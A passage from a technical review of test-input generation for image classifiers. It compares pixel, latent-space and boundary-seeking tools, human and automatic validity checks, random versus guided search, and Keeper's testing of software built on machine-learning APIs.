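They found no clear evidence that the larger step harmed validity or label preservation. The totals mostly support this finding: real errors made up 38 per cent of the misclassified pictures at the smaller step and 33 per cent at the larger one, which found far more errors in all. House numbers with diffusion are an exception, because the larger step raised the number of misclassified pictures from 66 to 95 but cut real errors from 15 to 4.

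### Counting the judges' disagreements

The judges often disagreed, and the percentages depend on how those pictures are counted. Maryam and colleagues write that they excluded disagreements from the analysis, but in practice they kept these pictures in the total and didn't count them as valid. The GAN's validity rate on CIFAR-10 is therefore 22 out of 69, or 32 per cent. The other 47 pictures include some that both judges rejected and some on which they disagreed.

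In their earlier study with 220 judges, Riccio and Tonella left disputed pictures out of the total as well as the valid count, which gives higher percentages. For Sinvad's 100 house numbers, the two judges agreed on 74 pictures and accepted 67 of them, a validity rate of 90 per cent. The later method counts all 100 pictures and would give 67 per cent. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) uses a third approach, in which judges can answer "unsure" and the share of such pictures becomes a separate ambiguity score. This is more informative, because a picture that divides the judges differs from one that nobody recognises.

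### Pixels, latent vectors and drawn shapes

Riccio and Tonella compared five tools, which between them change three kinds of things. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. DeepXplore adds small patches, blacks out squares or alters the brightness, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. Both also try to activate as many of the tested network's neurons as possible, so they need access to its internals. Sinvad changes latent vectors, and a tool called Feature Perturbations changes the output of a GAN's first layers, which control large-scale features of the picture. DeepJanus converts a digit into a drawn outline, moves the control points of its curves and redraws the digit.

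Every test started from a 5 in the digit tasks and from a pizza in ImageNet. Each tool supplied 100 misclassified pictures per digit task. The table gives the percentage of pictures that were valid and the percentage of those valid pictures that kept their label. The last two columns show estimates, based on these percentages, of how many of the 100 pictures were real errors, excluding any on which the judges disagreed.

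| Tool | MNIST valid / label kept | House numbers valid / label kept | Real errors, MNIST | Real errors, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 69 | 41 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 98 | 35 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 56 | 6 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 50 | 28 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | 89 | 4 |

On house numbers, the five tools preserved the label in an average of only 38 per cent of valid pictures. Sinvad and DeepJanus tied for the lowest rate.

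The pixel tools find the most real errors on house numbers, but Riccio and Tonella argue that they are better suited to security testing. The noise these tools add rarely occurs in a real photograph unless the camera is faulty, and a slightly altered test image adds little to the test set. A latent search can produce digits that nobody has written, but each one must be checked. Riccio and Tonella suggest combining the two, with a generator supplying new pictures, a filter removing the invalid ones, and a pixel tool making small changes to the rest.

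DeepJanus depends on how well its outlines fit the task. They suit MNIST, which consists of pale digits on black. They produced black-and-white drawings when applied to colour photographs of house numbers. Riccio and Tonella found no usable outline for ImageNet.

The ImageNet results cover only 20 pictures per tool. All 20 from Feature Perturbations were valid and kept their label. For Sinvad, which used the large GAN BigGAN here, the judges agreed on only ten pictures and accepted six. Riccio and Tonella think Feature Perturbations did better because it keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen in training, which Sinvad does not do. Maryam and colleagues adopted such a limit in step 7 of their program, and preliminary trials convinced them that validity depends on it. Their GAN results on CIFAR-10 show that the limit doesn't guarantee that a picture keeps its label.

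### Automatic validators

Having two people look at every picture is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tested two programs designed to recognise invalid ones. Both use a VAE trained on the same data as the classifier. A VAE rebuilds a picture more accurately when it resembles the training data, so a large difference between a picture and its rebuilt version suggests that the picture doesn't belong to the task.

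The programs differ in how they set the limit. SelfOracle fits a curve to the errors on the training pictures and sets the limit so that only a chosen share of those pictures, here 0.01 per cent, would fail. DAIV also needs a set of pictures from outside the task, such as clothes when the task is digits, and picks the limit that best separates the two sets.

Averaged over tools and datasets, the validators matched people's judgements on 78 per cent of the pictures. The simplest possible rule, calling every picture valid, would have matched them on about 88 per cent, averaged in the same way, because people accepted most of the pictures. Taken individually, SelfOracle reached about 82 per cent and DAIV about 75.

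Many of the mistakes were rejections of pictures that people could read. MNIST backgrounds are completely black, so slight grey noise behind a digit makes it unlike anything in the training data. On DeepXplore's MNIST pictures, DAIV agreed with people 11 per cent of the time and SelfOracle 16 per cent. Both rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, although people accepted 61 per cent of those on which they agreed with one another.

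On ImageNet the validators made the opposite mistake and accepted every picture, including the ones from Sinvad that people called meaningless. ImageNet contains so many textures, edges and colours that a VAE trained on it can rebuild almost anything, so a patchwork of fur, leaves and metal has a low error even if it shows no object. DAIV's outside pictures didn't help, because they were photographs of celebrities and shared too many features with ImageNet for any limit to separate the two sets.

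Validators of this kind are also unreliable for assessing images found by latent search. They passed at least 97 per cent of Sinvad's images on every dataset, which is unsurprising when the generator and the validator are trained on the same data. They also don't check whether an image still matches its label, so a VAE would accept a clear 1 that began as a 5.

### Search against random sampling

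If almost every latent vector gives a plausible picture, a tester could draw vectors at random and keep the pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The benchmark by Maryam and colleagues compares generators with one another, not with random draws. Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) did make this comparison in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, and random sampling did better.

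They used a conditional VAE with 32 latent numbers. It takes a class and a vector, so each picture comes with an intended label. The guided version used particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidates moves through the latent space, each drawn towards good positions that it or the others have found. It maximised

w₁ (e^σ − 1) / (e^σ + 1) + w₂ Σ e^(−uᵢ²),

where σ is the classifier's uncertainty, the uᵢ are the latent numbers, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. The first term rewards uncertainty. The second is largest when all the latent numbers are zero, and so favours typical pictures. To estimate σ, the program has to run the classifier many times on the same picture, each time with some neurons switched off at random.

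Both methods ran until they had 1,000 misclassified pictures. People then removed those that were unrealistic or didn't match their intended label. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes.

| | MNIST, search | MNIST, random | Fashion, search | Fashion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,324 | 300,256 | 3,617 | 12,128 |
| Computing time | 17 min 50 s | 5 min 42 s | 23 min 13 s | 6 min 57 s |
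| Misclassified | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Left after human check | 310 | 663 | 542 | 687 |

On MNIST, random sampling needed 90 times as many pictures as search but less than a third of the computing time, and its failures were more than twice as likely to survive the human check. Each usable failure took about 3.5 seconds of computing with search and 0.5 seconds without. Checking added more time than that, because a person spent 1.7 seconds on every digit, including the ones rejected. The total per usable failure was about 8.9 seconds with search and 3.1 without. On Fashion-MNIST, the totals were 6.3 and 3.5 seconds.

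The result depends heavily on the objective function. Calculating uncertainty takes a lot of computation, and uncertainty is an indirect guide to errors, since fewer than a third of the pictures found by search were misclassified. Classifiers also tend to be unsure about pictures that people find unclear, which would explain why so few were usable. Byun and colleagues limit their conclusion to "the given fitness function". Maryam and colleagues used an objective that needs only one run of the classifier per picture and measures the distance to an error directly, so it might have done better in the same trial. The classifiers were also small and fast. With a model that takes a second per query, testing 300,256 random pictures would take three and a half days.

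A more recent comparison favours guided search over random sampling. Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026), in *ATLAS-AL*, gave random sampling and four guided methods 650 queries each in the latent space of a conditional generator. The goal was to find images that the classifier assigned to a chosen wrong class, such as an image generated as a stingray but classified as a great white shark. They tried 20 pairs of classes per classifier. The guided methods were their own ATLAS, two established attacks (NES and SignHunter), and the Bayesian method of Ru and colleagues. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the guided methods. The last two columns leave out the Bayesian method because it stops at its first success.

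| Classifier | Pairs solved, random | Pairs solved, guided | Failing pictures per pair, random | Failing pictures per pair, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 26% | 75–100% | 1.2 | 174–255 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 85% | 95–100% | 10.9 | 203–307 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 55% | 85–100% | 15.3 | 115–195 |

Random draws solved 85 per cent of the pairs on the CIFAR-10 classifier, so guided search adds little there for a tester who needs only one failing picture. It helps much more when the tester wants many, because the guided methods found about 20 to 30 times as many as random draws. Larger sets can also reveal what the classifier relies on. Every stingray picture that ATLAS found for the shark target showed open ocean, which suggests that the water mattered more than the fish. But some of the pictures these methods find are variations on one success.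 ATLAS found fewer failing pictures than NES or SignHunter because it uses some of its queries to search unexplored regions.

Gibson and colleagues take the class given to the generator as the true label. Their counts therefore correspond to the second number in each group of the benchmark table, before anyone checks whether the picture is valid or still shows a stingray. The human check widened the gap between the two methods in Byun's study, and it could change the ranking in Gibson's too. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026), however, reports both better validity and more faults with guided mixing of latent vectors than with a random method.

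In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) tested Sinvad on six classifiers, with 100 starting images per classifier and 10,000 generated pictures per starting image. Sinvad changed the classifier's answer for only 29 to 44 per cent of the starting images, compared with 98 or 99 per cent for Mimicry, a newer tool, and 100 per cent for LATTE, their own tool.

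LATTE uses no feedback from the classifier when generating pictures. It encodes the starting image and an image from another class as vectors, moves part of the way from the first to the second, and decodes the result. With 10,000 moves per image, some going halfway to another class, it would be surprising if the classifier's answer never changed. It is harder to tell whether the picture has changed class as well. Duan and colleagues used DINOv2, a network that turns pictures into vectors for comparison, to measure how far each picture had drifted from its original. On MNIST the average distance was 0.11 for LATTE, 0.13 for Sinvad and 0.16 for Mimicry. They treat a changed answer as a sign of an unstable decision and not as a definite error. A small distance can't confirm an error, because one extra stroke can turn a 1 into a 7 while leaving most of the picture as it was.

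## Inputs on the border between two classes, or with chosen features

Most of the latent searches above aimed at any wrong answer or at one wrong class. A tester can also set a more specific target, such as a picture that a classifier scores equally as "5" and "6", or a misread 5 that leans to the left and has thin strokes. Equal scores are a target distribution over classes, and the pictures that produce it are boundary inputs. For the misread 5, the search has to produce the wanted output and also meet conditions on the input itself, namely its lean and stroke width.

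### What equal scores can show

A wrong answer to a clear picture is a fault, but giving two classes equal scores may be correct. If half of all people read a scribble as a 5 and half as a 6, a classifier can't do better than 50 per cent for each. If everyone reads it as a 5, the classifier should give 5 nearly 100 per cent, and a nearly even split is a fault even if 5 scores slightly higher. If nobody recognises a digit, the picture is not a valid test input.

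Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call a picture truly ambiguous if more than one class has a non-zero probability of being its correct label. This ambiguity depends only on the task, while the decision boundary depends on the classifier. They describe the ambiguous pictures as a band between two classes. A good classifier's boundary runs inside the band. Where the boundary leaves the band, the pictures between the two clearly belong to one class, but the classifier assigns them to the other. So if people can classify a boundary picture without hesitation, the boundary has left the band there, and there are probably outright errors nearby.

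A classifier's uncertainty is a poor guide to ambiguity. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST test images with the most uncertain predictions and considered only 18 possibly ambiguous. Some of the others were invalid, and some were ordinary digits that the network should have scored highly.

They also made ambiguous pictures without using the classifier under test. They trained an autoencoder on two classes at a time, forced the latent vectors of the two classes apart, and decoded vectors from the gap between them. Classifiers trained on ordinary digits ranked the two intended classes highest for only 32 per cent of these pictures. After training with similar ambiguous pictures, the classifiers did so for 95 per cent. The intended classes come from the generator rather than from human judges, but the result suggests that classifiers can also fail by missing one of two reasonable labels.

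### Mimicry

Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, built a tool called Mimicry that searches for boundary inputs directly. It uses StyleGAN, a type of GAN that first converts random numbers and a class label into a latent vector with a separate part for each layer of the generator. In the version called StyleGAN2, the first three parts mostly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones control colour. The search works as follows:

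1. Train a StyleGAN on the classifier's training data, or take a ready-made one, and choose a starting class, such as 5.
2. Generate a picture of that class. If the classifier already gets it wrong, draw another.
3. Take the class with the second-highest probability, such as 6, as the target class and generate a latent vector for it.
4. Mix the two vectors layer by layer. Layer i of the new vector is κᵢ times the starting vector's layer plus (1 − κᵢ) times the target vector's layer. Begin with many random sets of weights κ.
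5. Turn the mixtures into pictures, run the classifier on them, and let an evolutionary algorithm improve the weights. Repeat until the search has used 15,000 queries.

A weight of 0.9 in the early layers and 0.2 in the last layers would keep most of the starting picture's shape but take most of the colour from the target. If a third class is found to be closer during the search, the target can change.

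The main objective, which the search minimises, is

|p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ is the probability of the starting class and p₂ that of the target class. A second objective rewards sets of weights unlike those already found. The formula has a weakness. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45 give 0.053, while 0.30 and 0.28 give a better score of 0.034, although 42 per cent of the probability then lies with other classes. Weißl and colleagues avoid this problem in their evaluation by measuring the straight-line distance between the classifier's output and an exact 50/50 split. With ten classes, that distance is at most 0.08 in the first case and at least 0.33 in the second.

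The researchers tested Mimicry on five datasets, including ImageNet cut down to ten classes of fish and birds, and asked for 100 boundary pictures per dataset. They compared it with Sinvad and DeepJanus, giving all three tools the same limit of 15,000 queries per picture. Mimicry's pictures were closer to the boundary than those of both baselines on every dataset, although its lead over Sinvad on MNIST could be due to chance. The researchers don't report a hit rate, such as the share of pictures within a set distance of an even split between the two classes.

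The table shows the percentage of pictures that "escaped", meaning that the starting class was no longer among the classifier's top two. It also shows the average time in seconds for 15,000 queries.

| Dataset | Escaped: Mimicry | Escaped: Sinvad | Escaped: DeepJanus | Time: Mimicry | Time: Sinvad | Time: DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 1 | 2 | 79 | 3 | 4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0 | 5 | 13 | 77 | 3 | 8 |
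| House numbers | 1 | 23 | 28 | 78 | 4 | 105 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 30 | – | 81 | 5 | – |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 7 | 59 | – | 413 | 8 | – |

A low escape rate is weak evidence of success, because a tool that returned its starting picture unchanged would score zero. The comparison also favors Mimicry, because neither baseline targets a chosen pair of classes. In addition, Sinvad stopped after the smallest possible number of queries on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because of its shrinking mutations.

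There is also no random baseline. Any gradual change from a 5 to a 6 has to cross a boundary, so 15,000 random mixtures of the two vectors would probably include some with nearly equal scores. Repeatedly halving a single path between the vectors would find a point where the model's answer changes, to within a thousandth of the path's length, in about ten queries.

### How people read boundary pictures

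Weißl and colleagues also showed ten pictures per tool and dataset to about 20 people, who ticked every class they recognised. The table gives the percentages of judgements that included the starting class, the target class and at least one class.

| Dataset | Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46 / 42 / 97 | 36 / 27 / 79 | 69 / 9 / 83 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 42 / 28 / 94 | 27 / 21 / 76 | 27 / 21 / 82 |
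| House numbers | 24 / 33 / 87 | 13 / 23 / 67 | 33 / 8 / 79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47 / 9 / 80 | 26 / 12 / 59 | – |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 19 / 6 / 71 | 24 / 6 / 71 | – |

For Mimicry's MNIST digits, people chose the starting class and the target class about equally often, as expected if the pictures were ambiguous and the classifier was right to split its prediction evenly between the two. On CIFAR-10, they chose the starting class five times as often as the target, which suggests that many of the even splits were faults. On ImageNet, they seldom chose either. The ten ImageNet classes include three kinds of shark and two kinds of ray, which many people might confuse even in a clear photograph.

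Weißl and colleagues add the first two percentages and count a high total as a success, so their measure favours ambiguous pictures and doesn't distinguish them from faults. The averages can't distinguish them either, because a 46/42 split would also appear if half the pictures were clear 5s and half were clear 6s, in which case every even split would be a fault.

Separating the two requires the answers for each picture, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, collected on a large scale. They steered a diffusion model while it removed noise, changing the picture at each step to bring the classifier's output closer to a chosen split. For an even split between 3 and 7, the loss is

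−½ ln p(3) − ½ ln p(7).

The loss is 0.69 when the two classes get a probability of 0.50 each and 1.24 when they get 0.30 and 0.28, so it penalises probability that goes to other classes. Some pictures were instead made with two classifiers, with one classifier's output steered towards 3 and the other's towards 7.

After exclusions, 246 people gave 116,715 answers about 19,943 pictures of digits. Wei and colleagues count a picture as a success if at least 80 per cent of people chose either of the two intended digits and each of those digits got at least 10 per cent of the answers. If nearly everyone chose the same intended digit, they call the picture biased. Successful and biased pictures together made up nearly 80 per cent of the total. Each picture had only about six answers, so a single answer for the other intended digit was enough to turn a biased picture into a success.

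People's answers clearly varied for more than half of the pictures. People largely agreed on many of the others, where an even split by the classifier would be a fault. The classifier's uncertainty did little to distinguish the two groups. For a network called VGG, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and people's was only 0.08, but it rose to 0.74 after further training on people's answers. The first correlation may be low partly because the researchers had made all of the pictures to confuse some classifier.

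*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applied the method to facial expressions, such as faces between anger and fear, with 66 participants. It proposes that people differ in where they place the boundary between two emotions, so the correct split may also depend on who is asked.

### Pulling latent vectors towards the average

Merabishvili and colleagues studied how *truncation*, a common setting in image generators, affects the search for boundary pictures. Truncation moves a latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

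w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

With ψ = 1 the vector doesn't change, and with ψ = 0.5 it moves halfway to the average. For example, if the average is (1, 1), ψ = 0.5 moves the vector (3, −1) to (2, 0). Lower values of ψ give more typical pictures with less variety.

They used the StyleGAN models from the Mimicry study in two kinds of search. *Style mixing* truncates the starting vector, then uses repeated halving to find the smallest amount of a rival class that changes the classifier's answer when mixed in. It accepts only pictures very similar to the starting one. *First-flip* search lowers ψ step by step, without mixing, until the answer changes. In one case, people could not read the picture at ψ = 1, but at ψ = 0.55 it was a readable digit that the classifier got wrong.

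Each search ran until it had 25 pictures that changed the classifier's answer. Two people then judged whether each picture was still a valid example of its original class. The table lists the number of random starting vectors used, how many of the 25 pictures the judges accepted, and the average visual difference between accepted pictures (higher means more varied). The adaptive setting lowers ψ separately for each starting vector and stops once the picture passes an automatic check.

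| Search | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, no truncation | 504 / 11 / 0.19 | 431 / 23 / 0.24 | 275 / 13 / 0.42 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.8 | 461 / 16 / 0.22 | 718 / 25 / 0.17 | 252 / 16 / 0.40 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 455 / 20 / 0.15 | 392 / 24 / 0.17 | 158 / 17 / 0.38 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 448 / 17 / 0.14 | 526 / 25 / 0.17 | 118 / 16 / 0.34 |
| Mixing, adaptive | 161 / 15 / 0.25 | 169 / 22 / 0.21 | 255 / 13 / 0.42 |
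| First-flip | 499 / 19 / 0.16 | 93 / 25 / 0.23 | 266 / 16 / 0.39 |

On MNIST, moderate truncation nearly doubled the number of accepted pictures, from 11 to 20, but somewhat reduced their variety. The fault rate (accepted pictures divided by starting vectors) rose from 2.2 to 4.4 per cent. The adaptive setting reached 9.3 per cent and kept the most variety, but it barely helped on CIFAR-10, where a fixed ψ of 0.5 gave 13.5 per cent. With only 25 pictures per setting, smaller differences, such as 13 against 17 accepted pictures, could easily be due to chance.

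Although the study concluded that mixing was better overall, the first-flip search had by far the highest fault rate on Fashion-MNIST, 26.8 per cent. The number of starting vectors is also an incomplete measure of the computation required, because each vector needs several queries and mixing repeats its halving for each rival class.

The accepted pictures count as faults because the classifier assigned them a different class from the one both judges accepted. But the judges only answered yes or no about that one class. Someone might accept a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 as a 4, and also as a 9 if asked. A search that stops just past the boundary is likely to find such shapes, so some of the faults may be ambiguous pictures.

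### Aiming at a cell in a grid of features

An earlier tool, *DeepAtash* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023), lets the tester choose properties of the input. It divides the possible inputs into a grid by two measurable features. For MNIST digits these could be the number of bright pixels and the slant, and for film reviews the number of positive words and the number of verbs. The tester picks a cell, and the tool searches it for inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

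The tool redraws the outlines of digits, as DeepJanus does. It changes reviews by swapping in synonyms, adding a synonym after an adjective, or repeating a sentence. Its evolutionary search has three objectives: to get close to the chosen cell, to lower the score of the correct class relative to the best other class, and to differ from the inputs already found. It measures closeness by adding up how many cells away the input is in each feature. If the target is 10 to 14 positive words and 6 to 8 verbs, a review with 16 positive words and 3 verbs is one cell away in the first feature and two in the second, for a distance of 3.

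The paper reports that DeepAtash found up to 29 times more failures in the target cell than DeepHyperion, an earlier tool that changes inputs in the same ways but tries to fill the whole grid. That figure matches the result for one film-review cell, where one-hour runs found an average of 32.0 failures with DeepAtash and 1.1 with DeepHyperion. Over nine cells per task, DeepAtash averaged 16.0 failures to DeepHyperion's 1.4 for digits and 19.5 to 1.7 for reviews, or about 12 times as many in both tasks. DeepHyperion did better in one digit cell, with 2.4 failures to DeepAtash's 1.2.

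These ratios mostly show the benefit of spending the whole hour on one cell. A tester who wanted failures from every cell of a 20 × 20 grid would need 400 such runs. Zohdinasab and colleagues also chose their target cells from those that DeepHyperion had covered less than average or not at all, which lowers the baseline. They left out random search because it would produce few or no inputs in the target cell, but give no figures for it.

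DeepAtash searches for inputs the classifier gets wrong, not inputs it scores evenly between two classes, so an ambiguous input could count as a failure if the classifier chose a reasonable reading that differed from the label. To prevent this, the tool limits how far a digit can move from its original and how much the number of positive and negative words in a review can change. The researchers inspected a sample themselves and found that every input in it had kept its label.

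Zohdinasab and colleagues then trained the classifiers further on half of the failures. Accuracy on the other half rose from zero to at least 97 per cent, and accuracy on the ordinary film-review test set rose from 88.2 to about 89.6 per cent. They report no comparison with the same amount of extra training on the original data alone, so the new inputs may not explain all of the gain on ordinary reviews.

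### Changing one visual feature at a time

DeepAtash needs features that a program can measure, such as brightness or word counts. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) instead uses features that a StyleGAN has learned. Just before drawing the picture, the generator computes a long list of numbers called *channels*. Many channels each control a single visual property, such as glasses, eyebrows or lighting. The separation between properties isn't perfect, so changing the glasses may slightly alter the nearby shading.

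Their tool, Detect, works as follows for a classifier that decides whether a face is wearing glasses:

1. Generate a random face and run the classifier on it.
2. Use gradients to estimate how strongly each channel affects the classifier's score, and keep the 5 or 15 strongest channels in each layer.
3. Change one channel at a time by a fixed amount, in the direction that should lower the score. Keep the channel if the score falls by more than 40 per cent.
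4. Show the original face, the changed face and a map of the differences to a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts pictures), and ask whether glasses have appeared or disappeared. A majority vote over several faces decides whether the channel is relevant to the task.
5. For relevant channels, adjust the change until the answer only just flips, which gives a boundary picture.

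The tool tests each kind of channel differently. If a channel adds or removes glasses, the classifier's answer should change at some point. If it only raises the eyebrows, the answer should stay the same, and a large drop in the score is a fault regardless of where the boundary is.

Chen and colleagues used this to compare two classifiers that were almost equally accurate at recognising glasses, a ResNet-50 (99.7 per cent) and a vision transformer (99.2 per cent). Of the channels that strongly affected the score, 65 per cent were relevant for the ResNet but only 41 per cent for the transformer. The ResNet also reacted to eyebrow height and clothing, and the transformer to face width and lighting. The published counts put some channels in both groups, but counting altered pictures instead gives the same ranking (79 and 33 per cent relevant).

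Detect got much closer to the boundary than Mimicry for glasses, Mimicry got closer for a car detector, and there was no clear difference for dog breeds. Detect also changed the pictures less. For glasses, it took 1.3 seconds per face, compared with 97 for Mimicry, but the 1.3 seconds seem to leave out the gradient calculation, which took 5.8 seconds in a separate test. A tester without access to the weights would have to change all 9,088 channels one at a time, which took 140 seconds and found much weaker effects.

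Boundary pictures from relevant channels have no obvious label, since a face with faint, half-drawn frames may or may not count as wearing glasses. Detect therefore has the vision-language model label each one again as yes, no or ambiguous. Chen and colleagues compared several such models with 69 people and report high agreement on this task for all but one model. They don't report how many boundary pictures were ambiguous, so it is unclear how often the glasses classifier gave a borderline output for a picture that clearly did or didn't show glasses.

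## Testing software that acts on a model's answer

The searches described so far test a model on its own. But many programs use a model's answer to decide what to do next, and their testers need inputs that reach each part of the program. *Automated Testing of Software that Uses Machine Learning APIs* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Phoenix, a small fire-alarm program. Phoenix sends a photo to Google's image-labelling service and sounds an alarm if any of the top three labels includes "fire".

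Random photos seldom show fire, so they rarely test Phoenix's fire alarm. When a photo does show fire and the alarm stays silent, the cause may be Google's model or Phoenix itself. For one photo of a fire, the model's top three labels included "flame" but not "fire". Phoenix checks only for the word "fire", so it didn't raise the alarm even though the model had recognised the fire.

### From a branch to an input

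Wan and colleagues built Keeper to test programs like this one. It works out which model output triggers each branch, then finds inputs that should produce that output.

Keeper finds the outputs with *symbolic execution*, which runs a program with unknowns in place of real values and records the conditions for entering each branch. A solver then looks for values that meet the conditions. Running the model itself this way would take days, because an image of 224 × 224 pixels has more than 50,000 unknowns and a large classifier of the time did about 50 billion arithmetic operations per image. Keeper therefore skips the call to the model and treats the model's answer as the unknown. The solver returns the label "fire" for the alarm branch.

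Keeper finds the inputs with a *pseudo-inverse function*, a separate tool that performs the model's task in reverse. The tool only has to supply inputs that most people would expect to give the wanted output. It doesn't invert the model's calculations.

| Model's task | Example of a wanted output | Source of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, object detection | "fire" | Bing image search for the label |
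| Face detection | "joy" | Bing image search for "joy human face" |
| Text recognition | "Total" | The word printed on a background in various fonts |
| Document classification | "food" | Encyclopedia articles and web pages on the topic |
| Entity detection | a person | Sentences written by the language model GPT-2 |
| Speech recognition | "turn on the light" | Speech synthesis in several voices |
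| Sentiment detection | a score below 0 | Tweets already labelled positive, negative or neutral |

If several labels lead to the same branch, Keeper tests each one. For example, a program for a smart rubbish bin returns "organic" for the label "food" and "recyclable" for "paper" or "aluminum". Keeper collects pictures for each of the three labels, plus a blank image and some random ones for the case where none of the labels appears.

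### Why the inverse is independent of the model

The earlier searches used the model's output to choose candidates, so a miss usually meant that the search had failed. Keeper chooses its pictures without using the model, so if a picture that people would call a fire doesn't set off the alarm, that is evidence of a fault in the model or the program.

Wan and colleagues compare this to N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a disagreement between the versions reveals an error. The comparison works only if the versions are unlikely to share mistakes, so Keeper tests Google's model with pictures from Microsoft's search engine. A search guided by Google's model could continue until it found a picture labelled "fire", and would never reveal that the alarm doesn't respond to "flame". An inverse model trained on the target model's behaviour would have a similar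 weakness.

A single miss is still weak evidence, because image search also makes mistakes. *VLTest* (2026), a method for testing models that take both images and text, treats a wrong answer as only a "candidate" failure until a separate check confirms that the input is valid and that its expected answer hasn't changed. Keeper reports an *accuracy failure* when fewer than 75 per cent of the inputs meant for a branch reach it, without checking each picture in this way.

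This share is the branch's hit rate, which Wan and colleagues call its recall. It was 41 per cent for Phoenix's alarm. If a share q of the pictures showed fire and the alarm responded to a share r of those, the hit rate would be q × r, ignoring false alarms. Even if 80 per cent of the pictures showed fire, the alarm responded to only about half of those that did (0.41 / 0.80 = 0.51). Bad search results alone could explain the misses only if 59 per cent of the pictures showed no fire.

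Results close to the threshold are less certain. Keeper used 100 inputs per program in its evaluation, so a program with four cases to test would get about 25 inputs for each. With 25 inputs, a branch with a true hit rate of 80 per cent would score below 75 per cent by chance about 22 per cent of the time.

### Repairing the fire alarm and the rubbish bin

After an accuracy failure, Keeper takes the labels the model gave to the missed pictures and discards those that aren't closely linked to the original label in Wikidata, a public database of facts. From the rest, it repeatedly adds the label that most improves the hit rate, as long as the F1 score doesn't fall. The F1 score combines the hit rate with the share of triggering inputs that were meant to trigger the branch. For Phoenix, Keeper suggested "flame" and "ash", which raised the hit rate to 85 per cent.

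That figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because it comes from the same pictures that Keeper used to choose the labels. Wan and colleagues also report a precision of 100 per cent, meaning that only pictures from the fire search set off the alarm. This was an easy test, because the other pictures were blank or random. Phoenix joins the three labels together and searches the combined text for matches, even inside other words, so the repaired program would also sound the alarm for "fashion", which contains "ash".

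The rubbish bin's "recyclable" branch had a hit rate of only 13 per cent. One reason is that "aluminum" isn't among the 19,985 labels Google's service could return, so that label's preimage is empty. Keeper suggested "metal" instead, but the hit rate rose only to nearly 40 per cent.

### Results on 63 programs

Wan and colleagues tested Keeper on 63 open-source Python programs, mostly demonstrations, research projects and programming contest entries. They compared it with random real data (photos, tweets and speech clips), the same data with added noise, and *fuzzing*, which generated artificial pixel patterns, characters or sound. Each method had 100 inputs per program. The table gives the average percentage of branches each method reached.

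| Method | Image programs | Language programs | Speech programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper | 91.9 | 91.5 | 89.7 |
| Random real data | 74.5 | 85.0 | 54.3 |
| Random real data with noise | 73.0 | 65.2 | 54.3 |
| Fuzzing | 44.4 | 74.0 | 24.9 |

Keeper covered about 91 per cent of branches on average, but random real data reached just as many branches on 33 of the 63 programs. On Phoenix, Keeper reached all six branches and each of the other methods reached five. Keeper also covered every branch of the rubbish-bin program despite the 13 per cent hit rate for "recyclable", because one success is enough to cover a branch.

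Keeper found 35 failures in 25 programs: 24 accuracy failures, eight crashes and three pieces of *dead code*, branches that no test could reach. Testing with random real data found six of the crashes, and fuzzing found five. The other methods couldn't detect the remaining 27 failures because they had no expected output to compare with the program's behaviour. Most of Keeper's advantage therefore came from knowing what the program should do with each input. Random photos with human labels could also provide some of that knowledge, but the study didn't include such a baseline.

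*Keeper* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the study, covers 104 programs and reports about 95 per cent coverage and 74 failures. The new version of the tool also searches for related phrases, which helped with a property-management program that looks for the label "wall" in indoor photos. A search for "wall" had returned pictures of brick walls, and Google's model mostly gave them brick-related labels. The misses came from unsuitable pictures rather than a fault in the model, and a search for "office wall" found pictures that worked. An inverse that is independent of the model can therefore still supply the wrong kind of input for a particular program.

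In the same study, 21 developers each wrote two small programs and tested them with Keeper. They strongly agreed that 29 of its 39 failure reports pointed to bugs. For seven other reports, all of accuracy failures, they didn't consider their code faulty but were willing to adopt the suggested change.

### Exact scores and uncertain answers

Keeper could not target exact sentiment scores. Google's service describes a text's sentiment with two numbers, and one of the tested programs has separate branches for scores above 0.5 and between 0 and 0.5. People can write a cheerful sentence, but they can't tell whether the model will score it 0.4 or 0.6. Keeper therefore samples equal numbers of positive, negative and neutral tweets to try to reach every branch. It reports a failure if a branch receives both too many positive and too many negative tweets.

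Low-confidence answers caused a similar problem. One program in the 2022 study had a branch that ran only when the model gave a particular label with low confidence. Image search mostly returned clear examples, so Keeper failed to reach the branch and wrongly reported a fault.

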